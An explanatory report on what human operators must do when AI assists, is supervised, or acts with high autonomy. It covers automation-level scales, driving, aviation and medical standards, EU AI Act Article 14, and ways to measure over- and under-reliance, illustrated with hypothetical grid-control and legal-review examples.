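# Assistive, Supervisory and Highly Autonomous AI: What Each Level Requires of the Human Operator

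## What separates assistive, supervisory and highly autonomous AI?

When a machine takes over part of a job, the person who used to do it usually keeps working, but the work changes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform together with the technology they use, have followed that change through aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and now follow it through AI systems that recommend treatments, write software and operate computers. The roles an AI system can have differ in whether a person or the system decides what to do, and in which of them carries out the decision.

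In an assistive role, the AI offers information or a recommendation, and the operator decides and acts. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or answers for the system while it works, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool or a dispatcher in a control room. In a supervisory role, the AI chooses each step and carries out the task while the operator monitors it and can approve, correct or stop it. The operator has the final say, provided she intervenes in time. In a high-autonomy role, the AI decides and acts within limits set by people, who are involved beforehand, afterwards, or when something unusual happens.

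That list omits the combination in which software decides and a person carries out the decision, as when a courier drives whatever route an app sets. An assistive arrangement can turn into this one without any change to the software. If the operator carries out the top recommendation every time, the operator is only formally making the decision.

Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, distinguish assistance from autonomy by who controls the process. A person using an assistant keeps control and hands over well-defined parts of the work, while an autonomous system has more freedom to choose how to do the task. They surveyed tests of AI in data science and found that most cover either pure assistants or fully autonomous agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without instructions for each one. Few of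 the tests cover the intermediate case, in which a person oversees the steps and can halt them. At least in this field, then, the test scores are of little use for judging how a system performs under supervision.

### One control room, three roles

In a hypothetical regional electricity network, a storm has knocked out a high-voltage line. The power it carried has shifted to a neighbouring line, which is now at 108% of its rated load. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that such congestion can cause cascading failures and a large blackout. The control room operator must soon move power off the overloaded line.

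A cheap way to relieve an overloaded power line is to regroup the connections inside a substation, where lines meet on heavy conductors called busbars. If the station has two busbars, moving the end of one line from one to the other changes the routes open to the current. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) illustrates how a single such move can relieve an overload. It also explains that software is useful for this job because the number of possible groupings multiplies with every element in the station. In theory, ten connections and two busbars allow 512 groupings, and twenty connections allow more than half a million.

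In its first year, the software only proposes switching plans. It shows the operator three, ranked by how much load each would take off the line. She runs them through a load-flow simulation, which calculates how much power every line would carry after the change. She notices that the top plan relies on a line where a repair crew starts work at six. The software has no record of that work. She picks the next plan and sends the switching commands herself. Her role is to evaluate the plans, which requires enough time and knowledge of the network to find the fault in one that looks good.

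A year later, the utility lets the software do the switching. It opens and closes the breakers in a six-step sequence while the operator watches, with a hold button within reach. She still has to judge the plan, but now under time pressure. She must know which step the sequence has reached and what state the network should be in after that step. She must also know whether stopping at step four is safer than finishing, because a half-completed sequence can leave the network weaker than either the old arrangement or the new one.

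Supervising a machine involves more than watching it. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did most to define supervisory control, divided the job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started from these five stages when they observed 19 experienced developers working with AI coding agents. They ended up with seven stages, including waiting.

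In the third year the software runs the eastern district alone, within limits set by the utility. It may regroup busbars at eleven substations, may not load any line above 90% of its rating, may never disconnect the hospital, and must return control to the operator if two lines fail within an hour. The operator looks after the rest of the network and is notified about the eastern district only when something unusual happens there. Most of her work on the district now comes before and after the switching. She helps to set the limits, checks samples of the log to see whether the software kept to them and whether they were the right ones, and practises running the district by hand. Weeks may pass without her making a switching decision there, and when she does have to make one, two lines have already failed.

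Real control rooms are mostly still at the assistive level. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room, gives operators a set of different plans for managing congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It lists the advantages and disadvantages of each plan and leaves the choice and the switching to the operators. The group, which includes staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE, wants the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores more advanced modes. The American grid operator PJM takes a similar position. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), its chief strategy officer, writes that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

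The same software can serve in different roles. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid agent that its developers had trained for fully autonomous control and then turned into an adviser. It produces a ranked list of switching actions in under three seconds, and the operator tests them in simulation and confirms one. The operator's tasks therefore depend on how the software is used, and cannot be determined from its capabilities alone.

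### Ten levels and four stages

The practice of grading automation in steps comes from research on undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Human divers were reaching their limits, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed alone. The intermediate approach was for a person to program a machine, let it run for a while and take back control when necessary. With an experimental arm at MIT, the operator taught it the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, pressed a button, and could regain control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

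Sheridan and Verplank described automation as a scale of ten levels. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which later writers usually cite. The right-hand column, added here, matches each level to the nearest of the three roles.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | None |
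| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Assistive |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Assistive |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Assistive |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Supervisory |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervisory |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervisory or high autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | High autonomy |
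| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | High autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | High autonomy |

From level 7 upward, the computer decides and acts, and the levels differ only in how much the person is told. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) therefore counts levels 7 to 10 as autonomous operation. That seems right for a single action but fits a long task less well. An operator who learns of each switching step as it happens, and can prevent the next one, is still supervising the sequence even though every step is a level 7 action.

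A single number also can't show that some parts of a task are more automated than others. In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the operator (mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill) and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

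The control room example shows why the split is useful. In the first year, the software collects thousands of sensor readings without human approval, which puts information gathering near level 10. It forecasts the load on every line and always displays the result, which is roughly level 7. It narrows the choice of plans to a few, which is level 3, and switching is at level 1. When the utility moves the software to the supervisory role, the choice of plan rises to level 6 and switching to level 7, while gathering and forecasting stay at the same levels. The roles therefore depend on the last two stages, and an assistive system can still automate nearly everything that happens before the decision.

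The software had gathered no information about the repair crew, so the operator could not have found the problem by comparing the three plans on the screen, however carefully. She needed her own source of information. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that many AI tools for data analysis automate the whole analysis and leave the user only to agree or disagree with a recommendation, although the usual advice to designers is to choose a level of automation for each part of the task. The survey also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the software executes an action the user has chosen (level 10) and then only suggests what the resulting data might mean (level 4).

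Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the stages to define three modes for power grids, railways and air traffic. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the software may do most of the gathering and analysing and perhaps some of the choosing, but people carry out every action. Under "full AI-based control", the operator directs simple functions that each run by themselves, and can drop to a lower level of automation when something breaks. The mode in between differs from supervision as defined here because person and software work in parallel. Each can observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing. In the 1970s, Sheridan's group distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at once, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other.

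Levels can also shift from hour to hour. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptable automation, where the operator sets the level, from adaptive automation, where the system does. An operator who hands over the eastern district on quiet nights and takes it back before a storm is using adaptable automation. An adaptive system in US Air Force fighter aircraft takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. It has saved pilots' lives, though it may also make them complacent.

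According to the National Academies, critics have called scales of this kind unscientific and too rigid, and have objected that they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that levels can change over time and that they give designers a systematic way to study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale from full human control to full machine control implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and he would replace it with two separate axes. The load-flow simulation is evidence for his view, since it is entirely automatic and gives the operator more control than she would have without it. The ten levels still describe who has authority over a given step, but they are a poor guide to how much work is left for the person,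 because deciding whether to veto at level 6 can take a glance or an hour of study.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) presents a more recent scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Its "operator" directs everything the agent does, a much narrower sense of the word than the one used here.) *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort companies' own agents by risk, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. At the consultant level, the agent leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences, so the user's job is supervisory. At the approver level, the agent contacts the user only when a specified risk requires approval, which is already close to high autonomy.

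### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents and product pages often use the human's place in a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, instead of levels. With a human in the loop, the cycle cannot finish until a person does something. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it runs with nobody watching.

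With assistive AI, the operator is in the loop. With supervisory AI, she is usually on the loop, but she is in the loop if the software waits for approval before each step. With highly autonomous AI, she is out of the loop for routine cases and returns for exceptions.

These terms are not always used consistently. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, uses them with roughly the meanings above: "in the loop" for people who take an active part in the decision, and "on the loop" for people who check, monitor and supervise. But *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which covers teams that watch company networks for intruders, applies "human-in-the-loop" to a level where AI agents carry out defined security tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. The phrase can therefore describe an analyst who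 decides every case or one who sees almost none. When it appears in a contract or safety plan, it helps to ask whether the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. If it does, nobody is in the loop in the stricter sense.

Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind. An operator assigned to be on the loop can still lose track of what the system is doing. This leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has only been watching takes over slowly or poorly.

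### How to tell whether the operator is doing well

Such an operator has lost situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. In the control room, that means seeing that the line is at 108%, understanding that the storm damage next door is the cause, and expecting the load to climb when people come home and start cooking. Operators pick up much of this when they work out the switching by hand, but they have to seek it out deliberately when they only watch.

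An employer can also measure how well the operator judges the software. Suppose the software proposes 100 plans in a month and five contain a serious fault. Rejecting a faulty plan is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a sound plan is a false alarm. If she catches four of the five faulty plans and wrongly rejects ten of the 95 sound ones, her hit rate is 80%, her false-alarm rate is about 11%, and she has judged 89 of the 100 plans correctly.

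A colleague who accepts every plan without reading it makes the right call on 95. He scores higher on accuracy than she does, but he would let all five faulty plans onto the live network. She stops four of them but needlessly rejects ten sound plans. Her approach is better if a faulty plan does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is surely true when a faulty plan can cause a blackout and a needless rejection a few minutes' delay. A single accuracy figure can't show this, so a useful test of human oversight reports hits and false alarms separately.

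Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The colleague relies on the AI too much. An operator who rejected all 100 plans would catch every fault but rely on the AI far too little, and the utility would gain nothing from the software.

Automation bias and automation complacency are different kinds of over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of searching and judging for oneself. The operator shows it when she approves the plan the software ranks first without looking at the repair schedule open on her desk, or when she overlooks an overload because the software raised no alarm. Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable system less often than its real failure rate warrants. An operator who inspects one plan in fifty may therefore be complacent with one system and sensible with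 another. To tell which, the utility needs to know how often the software fails, and it may not yet know that for a newly installed system.

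## What do standards and laws ask of the person at each level?

An employer who counts an operator's hits and false alarms still has to define her job. Standards bodies have tried to do this mostly one industry at a time, while the European Union has written a single set of duties for many industries.

The best-known scheme, *J3016* (2021) from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5. The 2021 edition is still current, although a revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), divides AI in aviation into levels 0 to 3. In medicine, the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies software for the codes American doctors use to report their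 services. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, has levels for any industry.

The table leaves out levels where the system has no sustained part in the task or no contact with its user. The right-hand column, added for this report, gives the nearest of the three roles for each level.

| Scheme | Level | What the person has to do | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International | 1 and 2 | Watch the road and the system, and correct it | Supervisory |
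| | 3 | Be ready to drive on request or after an obvious fault | High autonomy, with a person on call |
| | 4 and 5 | Nothing while the system drives | High autonomy |
| EASA | 1 | Decide, with help from the AI | Assistive |
| | 2 | Oversee automatic decisions and actions | Supervisory |
| | 3 | Little or nothing during the operation | High autonomy |
| American Medical Association | Assistive | Interpret the output and write the report | Assistive |
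| | Augmentative | Use a score or category as one part of the assessment | Assistive |
| | Autonomous I | Accept or reject a recommended diagnosis or treatment | Assistive |
| | Autonomous II | Cancel a wrong action before it starts | Supervisory |
| | Autonomous III | Review results over many actions, and intervene if necessary | High autonomy |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 1 | Do the task with the system's assistance | Assistive |
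| | 2 | Stay in control while some functions run automatically | Supervisory |
| | 3 | Be ready to take over | High autonomy, with a person on call |
| | 4 and 5 | Nothing for part of the mission (4) or all of it (5) | High autonomy |
| | 6 | Nothing; the system can change its own goals or field of use | Beyond all three |

### Driving: from supervising to standing ready

At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver still has to notice anything on the road that calls for a response. SAE International calls this supervising, which covers watching the system and correcting it. If a child steps out from between parked cars, the driver must see the child, because the system may not. The driver must also be able to resume driving immediately.

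At level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic in good weather. It monitors its own performance and alerts the driver when she needs to take over. Until then, she need not supervise it, but she must be "receptive" to alerts. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Under SAE's standard, the driver must also respond to some faults without an alert, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but she need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

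At level 3, the driver may take her attention off the road, but she may not fall asleep. At level 4, she may also sleep, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

The chair of the committee behind the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there is "a very bright line" between levels 2 and 3 and no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". The industry uses the term anyway, and S&P Global describes carmakers that build "L2+" cars which a later software update could raise to level 3. Some are holding back level 3 products because most national regulators have not settled who would be liable. Such an update would change the driver's job, and someone would have to make sure she knew about the change.

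### Aviation and medicine

EASA defines its levels by the relationship between the AI and its user. At level 1, the AI helps a pilot or controller gather information, analyse it or make decisions. At level 2, it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it. Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on the first version of its AI guidance to explore level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent.

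A blogger's summary of that draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a further split between levels 3A and 3B. At 3A, a remote person steps in when the system alerts her. At 3B, nobody is involved during the operation, and separate software can oversee the system in place of a person. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports an earlier version in which a human could override 3A but not 3B. Guillaume Soudain, a software expert at EASA, told the magazine that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level, so most of the human work at 3B is done before the aircraft takes off.

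The American Medical Association classifies software by its output and how doctors use that output. For example, a program that examines photographs of the retina is assistive if it marks suspicious spots, and a doctor must then interpret the image and write the report. If the program grades the disease from 0 to 4, it is augmentative, and the doctor considers the grade along with other information. If it recommends a definitive diagnosis, it is autonomous at level I, even though a doctor must still accept or reject that diagnosis.

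At level II, the software must give the doctor a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The previous wording, in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, stated only that a doctor would have to take the initiative to contest such treatment. The 2026 text adds a duty to review performance, typically over multiple interventions. For an automatic insulin pump, that might mean reviewing several weeks of glucose readings to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals.

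According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, four years of feedback showed that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries between these classes, particularly between assistive and augmentative. Doctors also needed more guidance on when they had to interpret an output themselves. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified under this taxonomy, up from one in 2021, so mistakes about the boundary now affect many more services.

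"Autonomous" is the least reliable word in these schemes, so a hospital or airline that reads it in a brochure learns very little about what its staff would have to do. The American Medical Association applies it to software whose recommendation a doctor can reject. ISO/IEC 22989 reserves it for a system that can change its own goals or field of use without outside oversight, which describes none of the medical software above. SAE International avoids the word, partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands.

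### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* avoid part of this problem. In the paper's running example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022, and uses a single agent with the same model and tools throughout.

As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and completes lines of code. It acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion.

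As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan and divides the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. Both can add to a shared document, and she can take over the agent's part whenever it starts repeating the same steps or inventing references.

As a consultant, she comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions about which literature matters. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she may be unable to take over the work or edit its output directly. She has less control than a collaborator, although the agent still depends on her knowledge.

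As an approver, she decides beforehand which actions need her consent. The agent then contacts her only when it can't continue alone, such as when it needs a password, or when it needs her to confirm a consequential step. It chooses the datasets itself. Before writing the report, it proposes a format and waits for a yes or no. An agent at the consultant level might have asked her what the report should achieve.

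As an observer, the person can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent resolves or works around every obstacle by itself.

The agent is equally capable in all five versions, so its ability does not determine the user's role, as with the grid agent that became an adviser. However, the scheme is not enough to assign human duties, because its "user" may be another AI agent. A company could truthfully say that an agent has an approver even if no person approves its actions.

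### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these schemes, the EU's AI Act is a law. It requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. For example, a recruiter might oversee software that a company uses to score 400 applicants for a warehouse job.

Article 14 addresses the provider, here the firm that developed the software. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the software, specify them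 for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the recruiter's employer.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseeing person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The recruiter should know, for example, if the developer tested the software mainly on applicants for office jobs.
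- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The Act uses that term, and singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as this one does.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of staying a year, or a better match than 70% of the other applicants.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can interview the applicant in 312th place.
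- (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. If the software is halfway through sending out rejections by mistake, she can prevent the rest.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the double check disproportionate.

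Article 26(2) obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A recruiter who understands the scores but needs a director's signature to depart from them arguably lacks the authority. If she has the authority but only twenty minutes to review 400 applications, she is not adequately supported.

The two articles set out what two companies must provide. They place no duty on the recruiter personally, and her own obligations come from her employment. A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system at work is the deployer as well as the overseer, so the deployer's duties fall on her.

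Aviation gets these requirements through EASA, which proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to mefby, either a remote person or overseeing software can satisfy the article under the draft guidance. Allowing software is hard to reconcile with the article, which refers throughout to natural persons, unless the people who design and audit the software count as the overseers.

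### When the duties apply

These duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to start applying to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the obligations: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products that EU product-safety law regulates. The recruiter's employer therefore has until December 2027. It may have longer if the software was on the market before that date, because the Act then covers it only after a significant change in its design.

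### How well must the person perform?

Article 14 does not specify how many of the system's errors the overseer has to catch, how many cases she may handle in an hour, or what test she should pass first. The other texts are similarly vague. SAE International expects a level 3 driver to respond "in a timely manner", and the American Medical Association does not specify how long a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel a treatment lasts.

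The utility whose control room colleague approved all 100 switching plans unread could tick off all five items of paragraph 4, even though every faulty plan went through. It could prove that he had attended the training, understood the software, knew about automation bias and had a working stop button. A court might still find that nobody had overseen the system "effectively", as paragraph 1 requires, but it would have to decide for itself how many missed faults are too many.

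EASA comes closest to addressing this when it writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but EASA doesn't set a standard for a passing answer. The answer also affects how much evidence the software needs, because EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If a person verifies them badly, an unqualified tool enters service without an effective check.

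### Do levels describe anything real?

One objection to all these schemes is that a level describes the intended design, and people may behave quite differently. SAE International concedes that manufacturers assign the level according to what they intended, and that no complete set of tests could verify it. A level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the "fallback-ready user". A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it constantly, so the level doesn't describe that driver's job.

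The same gap appears when people always follow an assistive tool's top recommendations. If the recruiter interviews only the ten highest scorers and never opens the other files, the software has rejected the other 390 people. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scoring under data protection law in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left banks to grant or refuse loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

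Requiring a user's approval can also add little protection. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a user's consent. A safety framework might class only the first as dangerous, but the risks are similar if the second needs only a simple approval to start.

Defenders of levels can reply that a duty has to exist before anyone can neglect it. The sleeping driver has done something wrong because level 3 required her to be receptive. If levels followed behaviour, her car would have become level 4 when she fell asleep. The level also obliges a manufacturer that relies on her readiness to alert her and give her enough time to respond. Levels also help predict where problems will occur. SAE International considers monitoring the user most useful at levels 2 and 3, to counter misuse and complacency, because from level 4 upward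 the car can reach a safe stop without her.

That reply is a good reason to keep the levels for assigning duties, but it is not evidence that anyone carries those duties out. An employer that labels a tool "assistive" is making a claim about its staff, which we can check by measuring how often they depart from the tool's advice and how often they are right when they do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration until it passed. The certified level would therefore depend on the agent's competence as well as its design, and an agent built to run alone but bad at its job would be rated below the level at which its customers use it. The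 test also measures how much help the agent needs from an attentive tester, so it can't predict how carefully a customer will read the fiftieth approval request of the day.

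## What does it take to evaluate an assistive tool's output rigorously?

An advisory AI tool's mistakes do harm only if the operator acts on them. Careful reading won't catch them all, because a wrong answer can be as fluent and detailed as a right one. The operator also needs information from outside the tool and a routine for checking the output against it.

In a hypothetical legal case, a bakery wants to cancel its order for an oven that is six weeks late. Its lawyer uploads the contract to an AI tool, which drafts a two-page analysis. According to the draft, the bakery may cancel at once and recover its deposit. It cites three court decisions and a clause in the contract that allows cancellation when delivery is more than 30 days late.

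### Six steps for checking a legal draft

The lawyer first needs to know what kind of work the tool has been tested on and where it fails. Suppose the vendor tested it on questions about a single document, and her colleagues have noticed that it misses later changes to a contract. The vendor's average accuracy score is then a poor guide to how well the tool will handle a dispute that has also produced months of emails. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, warns in *AI Guardrails for Human Use* that the limits of training data are often hidden. In *The AI Danger In the Making*, it calls for tests in the setting where people will use the system.

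Before opening the draft, she reads the contract and writes down that the bakery can probably cancel, but only after written notice, and that she is about 70% sure. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to favor the first answer a person sees. Once she has read "may cancel at once", she is likely to search the contract for evidence that supports it. Two lines are enough, and they also let her check later whether the tool changed her mind.

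She then checks the draft's claims against evidence the tool did not supply. Its summaries of the three court decisions all favour cancellation, so she finds the decisions in a court database and reads them. Two match their summaries. In the third, the seller had refused to deliver, so the decision doesn't help a buyer whose seller is merely late. This step catches citations that exist but don't support the claim. Asking the same tool to confirm its summary would have been a much weaker check, since it could easily repeat the mistake.

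The fourth step is to look for what the draft left out, because a draft can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. The lawyer lists what any complete answer would need: the contract, later changes to it, the two sides' correspondence since then, the notice rules and the seller's best argument. The draft doesn't cover any correspondence. She asks the bakery for its emails and finds one in which the owner agreed to a later delivery date, which has not yet passed. The tool never received that email, just as the grid software had no record of the repair crew.

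When the lawyer and the draft disagree, as they do now, her firm's rule is to have a second lawyer answer the question from the documents without seeing either answer. Until he replies, the firm gives whichever advice is easier to reverse. Here it tells the bakery to wait, because a wrongful cancellation could put the bakery itself in breach. The rule guards against deferring to the answer that sounds more confident or choosing the one the client would like. The firm has to set the rule beforehand, because a lawyer who picks it after seeing the answers can pick one that produces the result she wants.

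Finally, she records why she rejected the draft: "Rejected. Client agreed to later date by email; third decision concerns a refusal to deliver." She also records a reason when she accepts a draft, which guards against approving by habit. If she can't state a reason, she probably hasn't checked the draft. Colleagues can also learn from the entries where the tool fails, which they need to know for the first step next time.

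Most of the experimental evidence concerns the second and third steps. The main argument for the others is that they catch errors those two would miss.

### Why 91% accuracy can hide seven missed errors in ten

To find out how well the lawyer evaluates drafts, the firm could give her 100 whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose the tool is right in 90 of them, with these results:

| | Tool right (90 cases) | Tool wrong (10 cases) |
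|---|---|---|
| She accepts the answer | 88 | 7 |
| She rejects the answer | 2 | 3, all of which she corrects |

If she replaces the two good answers she rejected with wrong ones, her final accuracy is 88 plus 3, or 91%. Seven of the ten errors remain, and someone who accepted every draft unread would have scored 90%. Her review improved the result by only one case, because she fixed three answers but spoiled two.

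As in the control room, a reader can miss most of the faulty answers and still have high accuracy, because sound answers far outnumber faulty ones. A second reader could reach the same 91% by correcting nine of the ten errors and wrongly rejecting eight good answers, but his clients would face one undetected error from the tool instead of seven.

Agreement rates are no better, because the same rate can go with different levels of accuracy. The lawyer agreed with the tool in 95 of the 100 cases. A reader who accepted all 90 right answers and caught five of the ten errors would have the same agreement rate and be 95% accurate. A reader who accepted all ten errors and rejected five right answers would also have that rate, but be only 85% accurate.

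The miss rate and false-alarm rate from the control room bring out the difference. Researchers who study AI advice call them over-reliance and under-reliance:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of the tool's wrong answers that the person accepts. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of the tool's right answers that the person rejects. Here it is 2 out of 90, or about 2%.

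The figures for the second reader are 10% and about 9%. A full record also includes a separate count of corrections, because a person can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

Researchers don't always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected because they measured appropriate reliance in some objective way. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance.

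If the lawyer writes down her own answer first, the firm can learn more. Suppose that on her own she is right in 80 cases: 74 of the 90 that the tool gets right, and 6 of the 10 that it gets wrong. Two further measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, use only the cases in which one of them was right and the other wrong:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often she switches to the tool's answer when she was wrong and it was right. There were 16 such cases and she switched in 14, which gives 88%.
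- **Relative self-reliance** is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the tool was wrong. There were six such cases and she kept her answer in three, which gives 50%.

The seven missed errors therefore have two causes. In three cases she gave up a right answer because of the tool's output, and more confidence in her own work might have helped her catch the error. In the other four she had made the same mistake as the tool, so she needed better evidence or more knowledge.

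*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that we can't infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. The lawyer and the AI agreed from the start in 78 of her 100 cases, so only the other 22 show how she treats advice. The denominator of a published percentage also matters. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people abandon because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By that definition, the lawyer's over-reliance is 3 out of 22, or 14%, although she let through the same seven errors.

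A person can also accept roughly the right number of answers and still choose badly among them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The lawyer rejected five answers. Had she picked five at random, she would have caught half an error on average, so catching three shows some skill. But with only ten errors to catch, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A firm with a good tool would wait a long time for enough natural errors to narrow that range, which is one reason to use planted errors, which are known errors inserted to test the reviewer.

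### Does it help to think before seeing the advice?

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools have borrowed them to counter automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and it misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs withheld the advice until participants had given their own answer,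 waited 30 seconds or clicked a button, depending on the design. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Success on the meals where the AI was wrong more than tripled when people were forced to think, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised the overall result by nearly five points. It rose by only one, so participants probably also rejected some good advice.

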